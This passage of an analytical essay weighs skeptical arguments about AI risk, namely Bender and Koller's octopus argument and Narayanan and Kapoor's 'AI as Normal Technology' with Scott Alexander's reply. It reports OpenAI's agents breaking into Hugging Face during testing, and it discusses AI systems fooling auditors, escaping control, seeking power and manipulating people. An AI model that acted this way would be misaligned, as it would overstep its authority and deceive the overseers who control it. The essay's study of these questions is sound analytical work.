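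Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training data also included photographs, records of whether people in a conversation understood each other, or exercises that label one sentence as following from another. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub contains *unit tests*, short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system able to interpret those tests might learn what Java means.

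These exceptions cover most of the systems that people now argue about. Developers train them on images as well as text, adjust them according to people's ratings, and reward them when their code runs correctly. By the 2020 definition, such a system is not a pure language model, so the argument doesn't show that it lacks meaning. Bender could reply that ratings and test results connect the system to the world too weakly to give it meaning. That may be true, but it is a claim about degree and needs evidence, whereas the 2020 argument was supposed to hold in principle, however much text a model read.

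### Copying, parrots and the Magic 8 Ball

Many people take Bender to be saying that models only copy or look up text. Her *Media* page lists a 2023 interview in *La Repubblica* whose headline quotes her as saying that ChatGPT is "only a parrot", and a 2024 interview in *Le Monde* with the headline "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to the 2021 paper by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" (quoted in Tyson's *LLM?*). His joke works best if being a parrot means reusing other people's words, as everyone does.

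In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender responds to this kind of comparison by saying that people do reuse learned phrases, but that they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. She is repeating the 2020 definition, and her reply does not depend on how original the words are.

The copying claim is a straw man of the 2020 paper. The octopus notices which words occur in similar contexts, generalizes from them, and can produce new sentences like the ones B used to write. Bender and Koller had therefore already granted what a critic shows by pointing to a new sentence written by a chatbot.

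Still, Bender's own wording encouraged the misreading. The 2021 paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot," and real parrots repeat what they hear. It also describes the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, which sounds like a collage. And Bender and Koller argued that to impersonate a person forever without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That treats a lookup table as the only alternative to understanding, although the octopus in their thought experiment was already using statistical patterns to predict replies.

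In November 2024 she went further, telling an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. That toy shows one of twenty stock answers whatever the question. If models were right by chance in the ordinary sense, they would score about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and they had been scoring far higher than that for years.

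On a more charitable reading, she may have meant that a model isn't trying to be right, and that its answers are true only to the extent that the text it imitates is true. This is a serious point about reliability, and it fits the 2020 paper. But few people in a lecture hall would get it from a comparison with a Magic 8 Ball, so the headline writers are only partly to blame.

### How much the octopus could learn

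The most thorough reconstruction of the meaning claim is *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay by the researcher Julian Michael. Michael first explains the story's purpose. The blogger Gwern Branwen had tried Bender and Koller's examples on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and found that it got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about bears. Michael thinks this misses the point. Bender and Koller argued that because the octopus lacks meaning, *some* sufficiently sensitive test will expose it. The bear example illustrates what the octopus lacks, so

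 a model's success on that example does not refute their argument.

That defense makes the claim very hard to refute, as Michael recognizes. He recalls a 2015 panel on a test of common sense, where someone asked one of the test's designers what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She said it would mean the test wasn't what they had thought it was. That answer is often right, because systems do find shortcuts, but someone who gives it every time is ignoring evidence. Bender and Koller come close to doing so when they discuss translation. They say that a model trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion if it could translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

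Michael's best objection is about colors. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every color word lies between "light" and "dark", between "warm" and "cool", and between "saturated" and "washed out", without knowing what any of those words refer to. If he then swims ashore and A shows him something light, something dark and so on, he can pick out lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael asks when the octopus learned what "lavender" means, and the only answer Michael can accept is that he learned it partly under the water and partly on land.

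Bender accepted some of this. In an online discussion at the conference where she presented the paper, she wrote that language has a lot of structure, so a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle use that structure to get a long way. Michael thinks the toehold could be tiny. In Java, a unit test may consist of a function, an input and the expected result, in that order. A system that predicts the next piece of text has to predict the result, which usually means working out what the function does. Bender and Koller had said that a human developer would need to equip the system to interpret such tests. Michael answers that the tests appear as part of the prediction task, and that noticing a regular pattern requires no special equipment.

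A repaired meaning claim that takes this into account might say:

1. Text contains a great deal of information about how meanings relate to one another.
2. It doesn't contain the link between those meanings and the world.
3. A system needs some such link, possibly a small one, before it can use the information as people do.
4. So a system that has only text lacks an essential part of meaning, however much it reads.

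This version is more plausible than the original, and Bender's remark about toeholds suggests she might accept it. It is also much less useful for dismissing current AI, since a system that processes images and runs programs already has a toehold.

Michael doesn't conclude that Bender and Koller were wrong. He thinks their argument is valuable because it draws attention to how a system produces its answers. A system that has learned correlations between words but not what causes what may do well until circumstances change. It also doesn't store facts separately from what encyclopedias, newspapers or schools commonly report, so its users have to supply the standard of truth.

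Other philosophers and researchers have restated the claim fairly but treated it as less settled. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), relate it to an older distinction between what an expression standardly means and what a speaker means by it on some occasion. The color example shows how far the octopus might get with standard meanings, but that doesn't help him much in working out what A wants from him when the bear arrives. Bender and Koller had claimed to have a definitive reason to think that language models couldn't achieve understanding. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues judged that nobody had such a reason, though they also thought it far from obvious that these models could ever achieve understanding.

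### Two proofs about text and meaning

Two mathematical results make the dispute more precise. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied what a system could learn from *assertions*, places in a text that give indirect clues to meaning. For example, a unit test shows that two expressions have the same value, but the system never sees the value itself. The system succeeds if it can label every expression so that two expressions get the same label if and only if they mean the same thing.

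That is possible if every expression means the same thing wherever it appears. One method is to put all expressions in a fixed order, check them one by one until an assertion confirms that one has the same meaning as the given expression, and use that one as the label. "2 + 3" and "10 ÷ 2" might then both get the label "5". The system would know that they are equal without knowing what five is.

But expressions in programs and in ordinary language often change meaning with context. "x + 1" is 3 where x is 2, and 8 where x is 7. Two expressions that match in one context may differ in another, and there are infinitely many contexts to check. Merrill and his colleagues prove that in such languages the task can become *uncomputable*, which means that no procedure is guaranteed to finish it correctly, however powerful the computer. They conclude that assertions don't give a system enough information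 to reproduce meaning fully.

This supports Bender and Koller, with qualifications. The proof is about a formal model, and Merrill and his colleagues discuss how natural language differs from it. The proof also rules out only perfect success, and doesn't establish how often an approximate system would make mistakes.

A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved the claim in its title, which is more encouraging for the octopus. One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Ann has a poodle" entails "Ann has a dog". The proof assumes that the people who wrote the training text follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, so that they tell the truth and don't waste words on what the listener can already infer.

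Such a person would rarely write "Ann has a poodle. Ann has a dog." The second sentence adds nothing, exactly as if they had written "Ann has a dog" twice. Redundancy therefore leaves a trace in how often sentences follow one another. If *x* entails *y*, then

p(*x*, then *y*) / p(*x*, then stop) = p(*y*, then *y*) / p(*y*, then stop)

Each side compares how likely the writer is to add *y* with how likely the writer is to stop. Dividing by the chance of stopping corrects for some opening sentences being more common than others. An ideal language model gives all four probabilities, so it can make the comparison without ever having seen a poodle. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that entailments can be recovered from an ideal model, and they recovered some from the predictions of a real model trained on text that followed Grice's principles.

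No real model is ideal, and real people lie and repeat themselves. Most pairs of sentences are also so rare that even a small error in the estimated probabilities could make the comparison unreliable. So the proof shows that the information can be in the text, but not how much of it ChatGPT has learned.

The two results are compatible. The first shows that a system can't always recover everything about which expressions mean the same, and the second shows that it could recover which sentences entail which if people wrote in an orderly way. Neither is about how language relates to the world, because entailment relates sentences only to other sentences. A system could know that poodles are dogs and still be unable to find the dog in a photograph. The second proof therefore doesn't undermine Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. It does seem to weaken their statement that text holds too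 little information about conventional meaning, since linguists use conventional meaning in large part to explain why some sentences entail others.

### From "no understanding" to "no danger"

Suppose that Bender and Koller are entirely right, and that today's systems understand nothing. A reader might infer that such systems can't disempower humanity, but that doesn't follow without a further premise:

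*A system that doesn't understand language can't carry out the long series of well-chosen actions that disempowering humanity would take.*

The 2020 paper doesn't contain this premise or discuss catastrophe. It makes a related but narrower claim, that the octopus fails the bear test because he can't connect words to sticks and bears. Bender came closer to the full premise in May 2026, in an episode of her podcast with Hanna, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). They were playing clips from a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. When the AI researcher David Krueger explained that he was worried about autonomous agents and not chatbots, Bender described agents as text machines that people hook up to other software to have "random actions taken in the world". Her description implies that agents could not carry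 out a plan, because their actions would be random.

In the same episode, though, Bender made a remark that counts against the premise. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited viewers to visit a zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. Hanna objected that intelligence isn't obviously what decides who dominates whom, and Bender added that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take us out". If viruses can kill people on a large scale without understanding anything, lack of understanding doesn't guarantee safety. Hanna also said that what matters about an agent is which systems people connect it to and how much control they give up, which would be a reason to worry even about agents that act at random.

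Bender believes that language models don't understand, and she sometimes talks as if agents were too erratic to be a threat of the kind Krueger described. But she doesn't derive the second claim from the first, and she thinks that systems sold as AI already do harm. So it would be unfair to answer her as if her whole case were "they don't understand, so they're harmless".

Whether or not Bender holds the premise, it fits badly with the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. If a break-in takes ten steps, and one in 20 possible actions works at each step, a system choosing at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. A system that kept track of which steps had worked and built on them would succeed far more often, but its actions would no longer be random.

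Bender and Koller's definitions allow two descriptions of what happened. Bender and Koller list computer file systems among the things that words can be about, so an agent that types a command and reads the result is in contact with part of the world its words refer to, and it might have learned some meaning there. Alternatively, the agents grasped no meaning at all, in which case breaking into a company doesn't require any. Either way, the premise fails for hacking. It may hold for tasks that need hands and eyes, such as building a catapult, but much of modern life depends on computers that an intruder can reach by typing.

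Someone could also make the premise about aims instead of competence, and say that a system without communicative intents doesn't want anything and so has no reason to seize power. This would deny step 2 of the risk argument, that the systems pursue goals. But a chess program has no communicative intents either, and it still steers reliably toward checkmate. The risk argument requires systems to steer toward outcomes, which they can do without meaning anything by what they write.

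Bender's argument is more helpful on the question of how to read the evidence. A read helpfulness into the octopus's messages because she was such an active listener. People do the same with chatbots, and when a chatbot writes "I don't want to be switched off", this shows only that the sentence was likely. In February 2026, after agents on the social network Moltbook had posted what looked like conspiracies, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter that Bender writes with Hanna and Decca Muldowney, dismissed the episode as "pure" hype. A person who worries about AI can accept this caution about interpreting text and rely on what agents do, since whether a break-in happened doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the transcript.

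### Why Bender refuses the terms of the debate

Bender's reasons for rejecting talk of extinction are mostly separate from her octopus argument. She first objects to the term "artificial intelligence", which she told KQED has never named a coherent set of technologies and has been used since 1955 to sell an idea. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) give an example from a film in which Bender appears. A speaker reasons that because language models find patterns in language, "AI" can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Using "AI" for both makes a text generator seem like an early version of an imaginary machine.

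This is a good objection to that speaker. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who describes the systems he has in mind by what they can do and could drop the word "AI" without changing any of his premises.

She also says that the debate goes wrong because "it is about something imagined, rather than something real". She caught a real slip by Sanders, who went straight from what could happen *if* AI becomes smarter than people to saying that rich people *are* building a runaway train without brakes. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), Bender compares some documents by people worried about AI to stories set in a world that another writer invented. Her examples are *AI 2027*, a web page that forecasts rapid progress toward superintelligence, and a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities. She argues that both make sense only to readers who already accept a picture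 laid out by Nick Bostrom and others, and that both are passed off as nonfiction.

The criticism fits *AI 2027* better, because *AI 2027* is a story about the future. The DeepMind paper reports tests of what existing models could do, and the results don't depend on whether the reader has heard of Bostrom. Any warning about an event that hasn't happened is about something imagined, so it should be judged by how good the reasons are for expecting the event.

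Her complaint about responsibility is stronger. Maréchal, the guest on the podcast, pointed out that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions, whereas the panel treated the machine as the agent and so excused the people who build, sell and install it. Hanna said much the same about Krueger. Bender conceded that Krueger did seem to hold the companies partly responsible, and guessed that this had attracted Sanders. However, the complaint and the risk argument can both be right. A company that trains a dog badly is responsible when it bites someone, even though the dog acts on its own initiative. If anything, the possibility that a system might act against its owner's wishes is a reason for stricter liability.

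Maréchal said that effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, were pouring money into congressional primaries. Bender replied that anyone who followed the money would see that neither the doomers nor their opponents in the industry represent most people's interests. *The AI Con*, as quoted by Eye magazine, adds that people who were really concerned about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, but that we see a rush to build ever-larger models instead. That is a fair challenge to a company that warns of extinction while building such models, but it doesn't apply to the people who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, since they wanted the rush to stop. Funding is a reason to check what people say, and that applies equally to LeCun, who runs an AI company.

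Bender's position has hardened over the past few months. On August 28, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter piece, written with Muldowney, about leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to "AI". In the notes to a November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026), she and Hanna accuse leading Democrats of responding to the midterm elections by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters. Calling them grifters implies that they know their claims are false, but earlier in the year Bender and her co-authors had described a subculture that fervently believes those claims. Both kinds of people may exist, but a reader needs to know which kind the Democrats have been talking to.

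All this makes Bender hard to place in a debate where everyone is expected to give a probability. Assigning her a figure such as 0.1% would misrepresent her, because she thinks that the question is badly posed and that answering it helps the wrong people. A faithful reconstruction would also include the advice that comes with her refusal. She wants senators to spend their time on labor, data centers and other present harms, and regrets that the Senate gave one of its nine AI forums to existential risk. Like the opportunity-cost argument, that advice depends largely on how likely extinction is, which the octopus thought experiment can't establish.

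## The claim that AI is a normal technology

Unlike Bender, who declines to forecast what AI will do, Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts. The writer Scott Alexander, one of the people they disagree with most, answered them at length and tried to be fair. Their dispute shows how a skeptical argument fares when a worried reader restates it carefully and the people who made it get to judge the restatement.

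### The argument of the 2025 essay

Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is more than 15,000 words long. The part that concerns losing control of AI goes roughly like this:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.
2. Where mistakes are costly, deployment takes decades, so people have many chances to steer it.
3. Whether people stay in control depends on how much power AI systems have, not on how intelligent they are. Power here means the ability to change one's environment.
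4. People get their own power from tools, including AI, so AI systems won't be much more capable than people who use AI.
5. People can therefore control AI systems without fully solving alignment.
6. So governments should build resilience, the ability to cope with harms that nobody foresaw, rather than restrict who may have powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the risk argument than the word "normal" suggests. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they describe the danger as capability leading to power and power leading to loss of control. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up on stopping capability from leading to power and hope to make powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

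Narayanan and Kapoor suggest many ways to control AI systems. Companies can audit a system before deploying it, monitor it while it runs, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can follow the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires. They can also use simple, reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them.

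"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that premise 5 depends heavily on premise 4. It says control is much more tractable if AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Otherwise, a system far more capable than its auditors might fool them.

The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for premise 1, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that did it. Premise 1 can be repaired by counting a system as deployed once a company connects it to real computers. But this weakens premise 2, since a company can do that the day it finishes training a model. In May 2026, defending the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. A system that escapes can do the same. Slow adoption is therefore a good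 reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but a much weaker reason to expect that people will keep control. The argument needs premises 4 and 5 to support that second conclusion.

### Scott Alexander's six objections

Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast, which came out two weeks before the essay. He wrote his reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on the project's behalf. It addresses six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses and quotes most of them at length, so readers can check his interpretation.

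Alexander begins with slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also described a sepsis prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Alexander objects that they are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for a hospital to buy a tool for them.

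Narayanan and Kapoor answered this kind of statistic in a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They noted that the American Medical Association was counting tasks like transcribing dictated notes when it found that most doctors use AI. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That breakdown is a better measure of how far doctors rely on AI than a single total. But Alexander had also said that his case rests mainly on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Figures about doctors don't show how much those groups use AI, and the essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

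The next thesis is that the world limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the limit is how much experience today's AI needs, which may change. One of his readers, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, wasn't convinced, because riders have to point the handlebars left to turn right, and learners do this without being told to or noticing. Perhaps evolution gave people most of the skill in advance, in which case how fast teenagers learn isn't good evidence of how fast a machine could.

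Alexander then defends the idea of superintelligence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. He cites a parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human, since "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good reply to the claim that the concept is incoherent. It doesn't address premise 3, that power matters more than intelligence, and Alexander says he isn't sure how much the disagreement depends on the concept.

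Alexander agrees that control methods like auditing are valuable while AI is near human level. Against something much more capable, he thinks they would be like using a secure website to protect yourself from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security and still worry about whether their own employees are loyal, which is their version of the alignment problem. The analogy works if AI becomes that capable. But his reply comes closest to a straw man where he describes Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario as one where AI "remains minimally-intelligent and unagentic". They had written that capabilities would probably increase indefinitely. They were optimistic because they expected people using AI to keep up, and he replaces that with a much worse reason, that AI will stay weak.

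Alexander's fifth objection is to the category of "speculative" risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero and more research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth until astronomers measured its path more precisely. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. Alexander answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. A quarter of those on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that.

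This is his strongest objection, but he infers too much from it. He concedes that they never explicitly tell policymakers to neglect speculative risks, but he reads them as suggesting it, and compares them to people who thought in March 2020 that the coronavirus was too uncertain to worry about. In the introduction to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, however, they ask governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to build resilience against catastrophes, so they aren't suggesting neglect, even if those measures may not be enough.

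Alexander's last objection is to putting off preparation for distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for whatever comes after the world they describe. They said that predicting it would be like foreseeing electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander took this comparison to mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, which he clearly labeled a guess. He argued that even a gap that long would not excuse waiting, since people now wish that earlier generations had been more careful with antibiotics and built more houses. His guess was reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor later said that people would still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

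Alexander also lists policies that both sides support, such as protecting whistleblowers, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps "75% allies". He does well on Dennett's rules about acknowledging agreement, but less well on the first rule, about restating the other side's position. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thanked him for a good-faith effort but said his response "mostly talks past us", because his cruxes weren't theirs, and they declined to answer him point by point.

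One of their examples was recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. Alexander expects this within two to ten years, and it is his main reason for thinking AI won't be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, where better designs can't remove them.

Alexander had noticed this difference. He called self-improvement the key disagreement and said it was "something of a sideshow" in their essay. They admitted that they should have been more explicit, and a footnote in their guide says that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement is therefore at least partly a crux for them, as Alexander had understood.

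### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better case for their most specific prediction. They wrote that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are wrong about either, premise 4 is doubtful.

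They reason that chess rewards fast calculation, whereas forecasting mostly doesn't. Much of the error in a forecast comes from chance, and nobody can remove it. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, makes this clear. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

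*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% will get a Brier score of 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster who says 70% will get 0.21. Even a superintelligence with the same information could improve on the first forecaster by only 0.01.

Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think that people have reached the limit. This baffled Narayanan and Kapoor. The section of their essay just before the prediction, titled "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology", explains that modern people can do more than their ancestors because of knowledge and tools. They asked whether Alexander thought they meant that a time traveler from the savanna could predict elections. Their complaint is fair, because we can't tell from how the brain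 evolved how well a trained team can forecast with polls and computers.

However, Alexander also had an argument that doesn't depend on biology. He says that in 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor would have named professional pundits as the limit of forecasting ability. The political scientist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, who did better, and later Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Each time, the best forecasters turned out not to be at the limit.

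Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they never thought the limit was fixed, since better data lowers it. Suppose better polls could split the events with a 70% chance into two thirds with a 95% chance and one third with a 20% chance. By the formula, the unavoidable part of the score would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.09.

But better data can't be the whole explanation. Superforecasters beat pundits largely by making better use of information that both had, which reduces the second part of the formula. If the experts of 1980 had so much room to improve, the claim that today's teams have almost none needs evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that simple tools in trained hands can "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze", but they don't measure how much room is left. Neither does Alexander, who admits in a footnote that people might already be at the limit.

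The prediction is also unclear about which tools people may use. The essay calls the tools "simple", and the guide adds that progress in AI will improve both people's forecasts and AI's. If a team can consult the best AI, it can copy the AI's answer and never do worse. In chess, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. A fair test would therefore have to specify the tools or check whether people can improve on the AI's forecast. If they can't, forecasting has become like chess, even though people using AI would officially be tied with AI.

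Some recent evidence counts against the idea that human forecasters are close to the limit of what is possible. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI won the tournament and that models that forecast better tended to score higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of graduate-level knowledge in many subjects. If AI can beat people by knowing more, those people weren't close to the limit. But the tournament covered technology ventures rather than elections, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerned trained forecasters, especially in teams, so the result makes their reasoning less convincing without refuting their prediction.

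On persuasion, Alexander overlooked an important qualification. The prediction is about getting people to act *against* their own interests. He asked whether someone who had seen only their own village could have imagined people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, but Jobs sold people things they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed this difference when discussing a study of AI's dangerous capabilities. In some of the study's tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. We can learn little from such results about whether AI could talk a guard into opening a door. Better evidence will be hard to get, because researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves.

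Even if the prediction about persuasion is correct, it is less reassuring than it sounds. An AI system could pay people to help, which would be in their interest, or lie to them about what is in their interest, as swindlers do. It could also talk to a million people at once, even if it were no more persuasive than the best human swindler. The prediction is about skill, but premise 5 also requires some limit on scale.

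### An almost tautological thesis

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to make their thesis much more modest. They restate its core as the idea that a long chain of causes connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, so people have many opportunities to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. They add that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt it, and that they are not AI skeptics.

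Almost anyone could accept the weak claim, including people who fear extinction, so it can't show that people can control AI without alignment or that governments should avoid restricting powerful models. Philosophers call it a *motte-and-bailey* when someone asserts a bold claim and, when challenged, defends only a modest one.

It would be unfair to describe the whole guide as a tautology, because it also repeats the bold claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say there that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They even say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, which could not be true of a tautology.

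Narayanan and Kapoor cause confusion by saying that anyone who shares their causal framework accepts the thesis that AI is a normal technology. Someone might agree that offices take decades to reorganize and still think that AI will be very hard to control. A charitable reader should credit Narayanan and Kapoor with the weak claim, which is true, and also hold them to the strong one, because they still assert it. Holding them to it would be uncharitable only if they had withdrawn it.

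Whether breakthroughs should count as evidence depends on which part of the view is in question. The guide notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap. A better model is no evidence against the claim that work changes slowly however good AI gets. But a breakthrough could easily bear on premise 4, which compares what AI can do with what people using AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds in response to new capabilities, as they did about hacking after the break-ins in the summer of 2026.

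Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "AI skeptic" is a misleading name for people who compare AI to electricity. They accept that AI will transform society but doubt that it will escape human control. Some of the confusion comes from their title, *AI as Normal Technology*. A sympathetic legal review in Jotwell predicted that the phrase would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI systems that chief executives could trust with most big decisions, and asks how anyone could call that normal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they thought it wouldn't convey that they were offering an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

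### Critics and replies in 2026

At least one other reader has independently raised many of Alexander's objections. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that the essay has significant flaws and remains popular mainly because people, "myself included", would like it to be true. That explains the essay's appeal but doesn't show that it is wrong. When a commenter on the forum version said that the post repeated Alexander, the blogger, who had not seen his reply before posting, agreed that the two overlapped a great deal. If two readers independently raise many of the same objections, the objections probably don't come from one person's misreading. Because Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point, later readers don't have their side of the argument.

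Narayanan and Kapoor gave a full answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, he agrees with them that AI will change employment slowly but is far more worried about its risks. He thinks that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

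Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that Thompson hadn't defined "extraordinary", and said they were supplying their own definition. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, if it restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. Under this definition, a law passed in the usual way that let an agency block dangerous models would be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third.

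They then argue that such measures take a lot of effort and would work badly for AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked at least partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather governments invest in resilience, but they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to do so. If that continues, they expect governments to be forced into the extraordinary measures they argue against. Premise 6 may therefore be good advice that governments won't follow, and anyone who expects them to ignore it has a reason to side with Thompson.

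In July, Narayanan defended the framework again in a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said it is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide had said that the framework would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have been undecided about this all along, rather than to have retreated. They had already written in May 2025 that they might be wrong about self-improvement and that the world needed early warning of it.

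Narayanan now thinks that companies could achieve some form of AI self-improvement in the lab. He argues that this wouldn't automatically produce humanlike AI, transform the economy or create a superintelligence. A cure for cancer, for instance, would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. This is a good reply to people who expect dramatic benefits immediately after a breakthrough, but it is weaker against the risk argument, because a system could seek power without running clinical trials. He also compares a "surprising number" of tasks to predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible. He doesn't say how many tasks he means or whether hacking is one of them.

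Narayanan was less fair to his opponents in the same talk. He imagined a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people, and said that anyone who treats this as inevitable and just hopes for alignment seems to be "against safety". The remark is a weak man as a description of people who care about alignment. Some people may think that way, but the AI Futures Project doesn't. Alexander had written that control is an important part of any safety plan, and his colleagues had signed a statement with Narayanan that AI shouldn't control technology companies.

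### What both sides signed

That statement is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of *AI 2027* wrote in November 2025 with the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed on eleven points:

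1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Alignment is unsolved.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
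8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

The thesis is not a tautology, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They add that a company couldn't produce strong AGI in a lab, because AI would need long experience of the real world first. So a company's announcement alone wouldn't prove them wrong, but a system that worked as strong AGI in practice would.

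The *AI 2027* team also concedes that today's AI is a normal technology, so it disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about how long that will last. Its members' median estimates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

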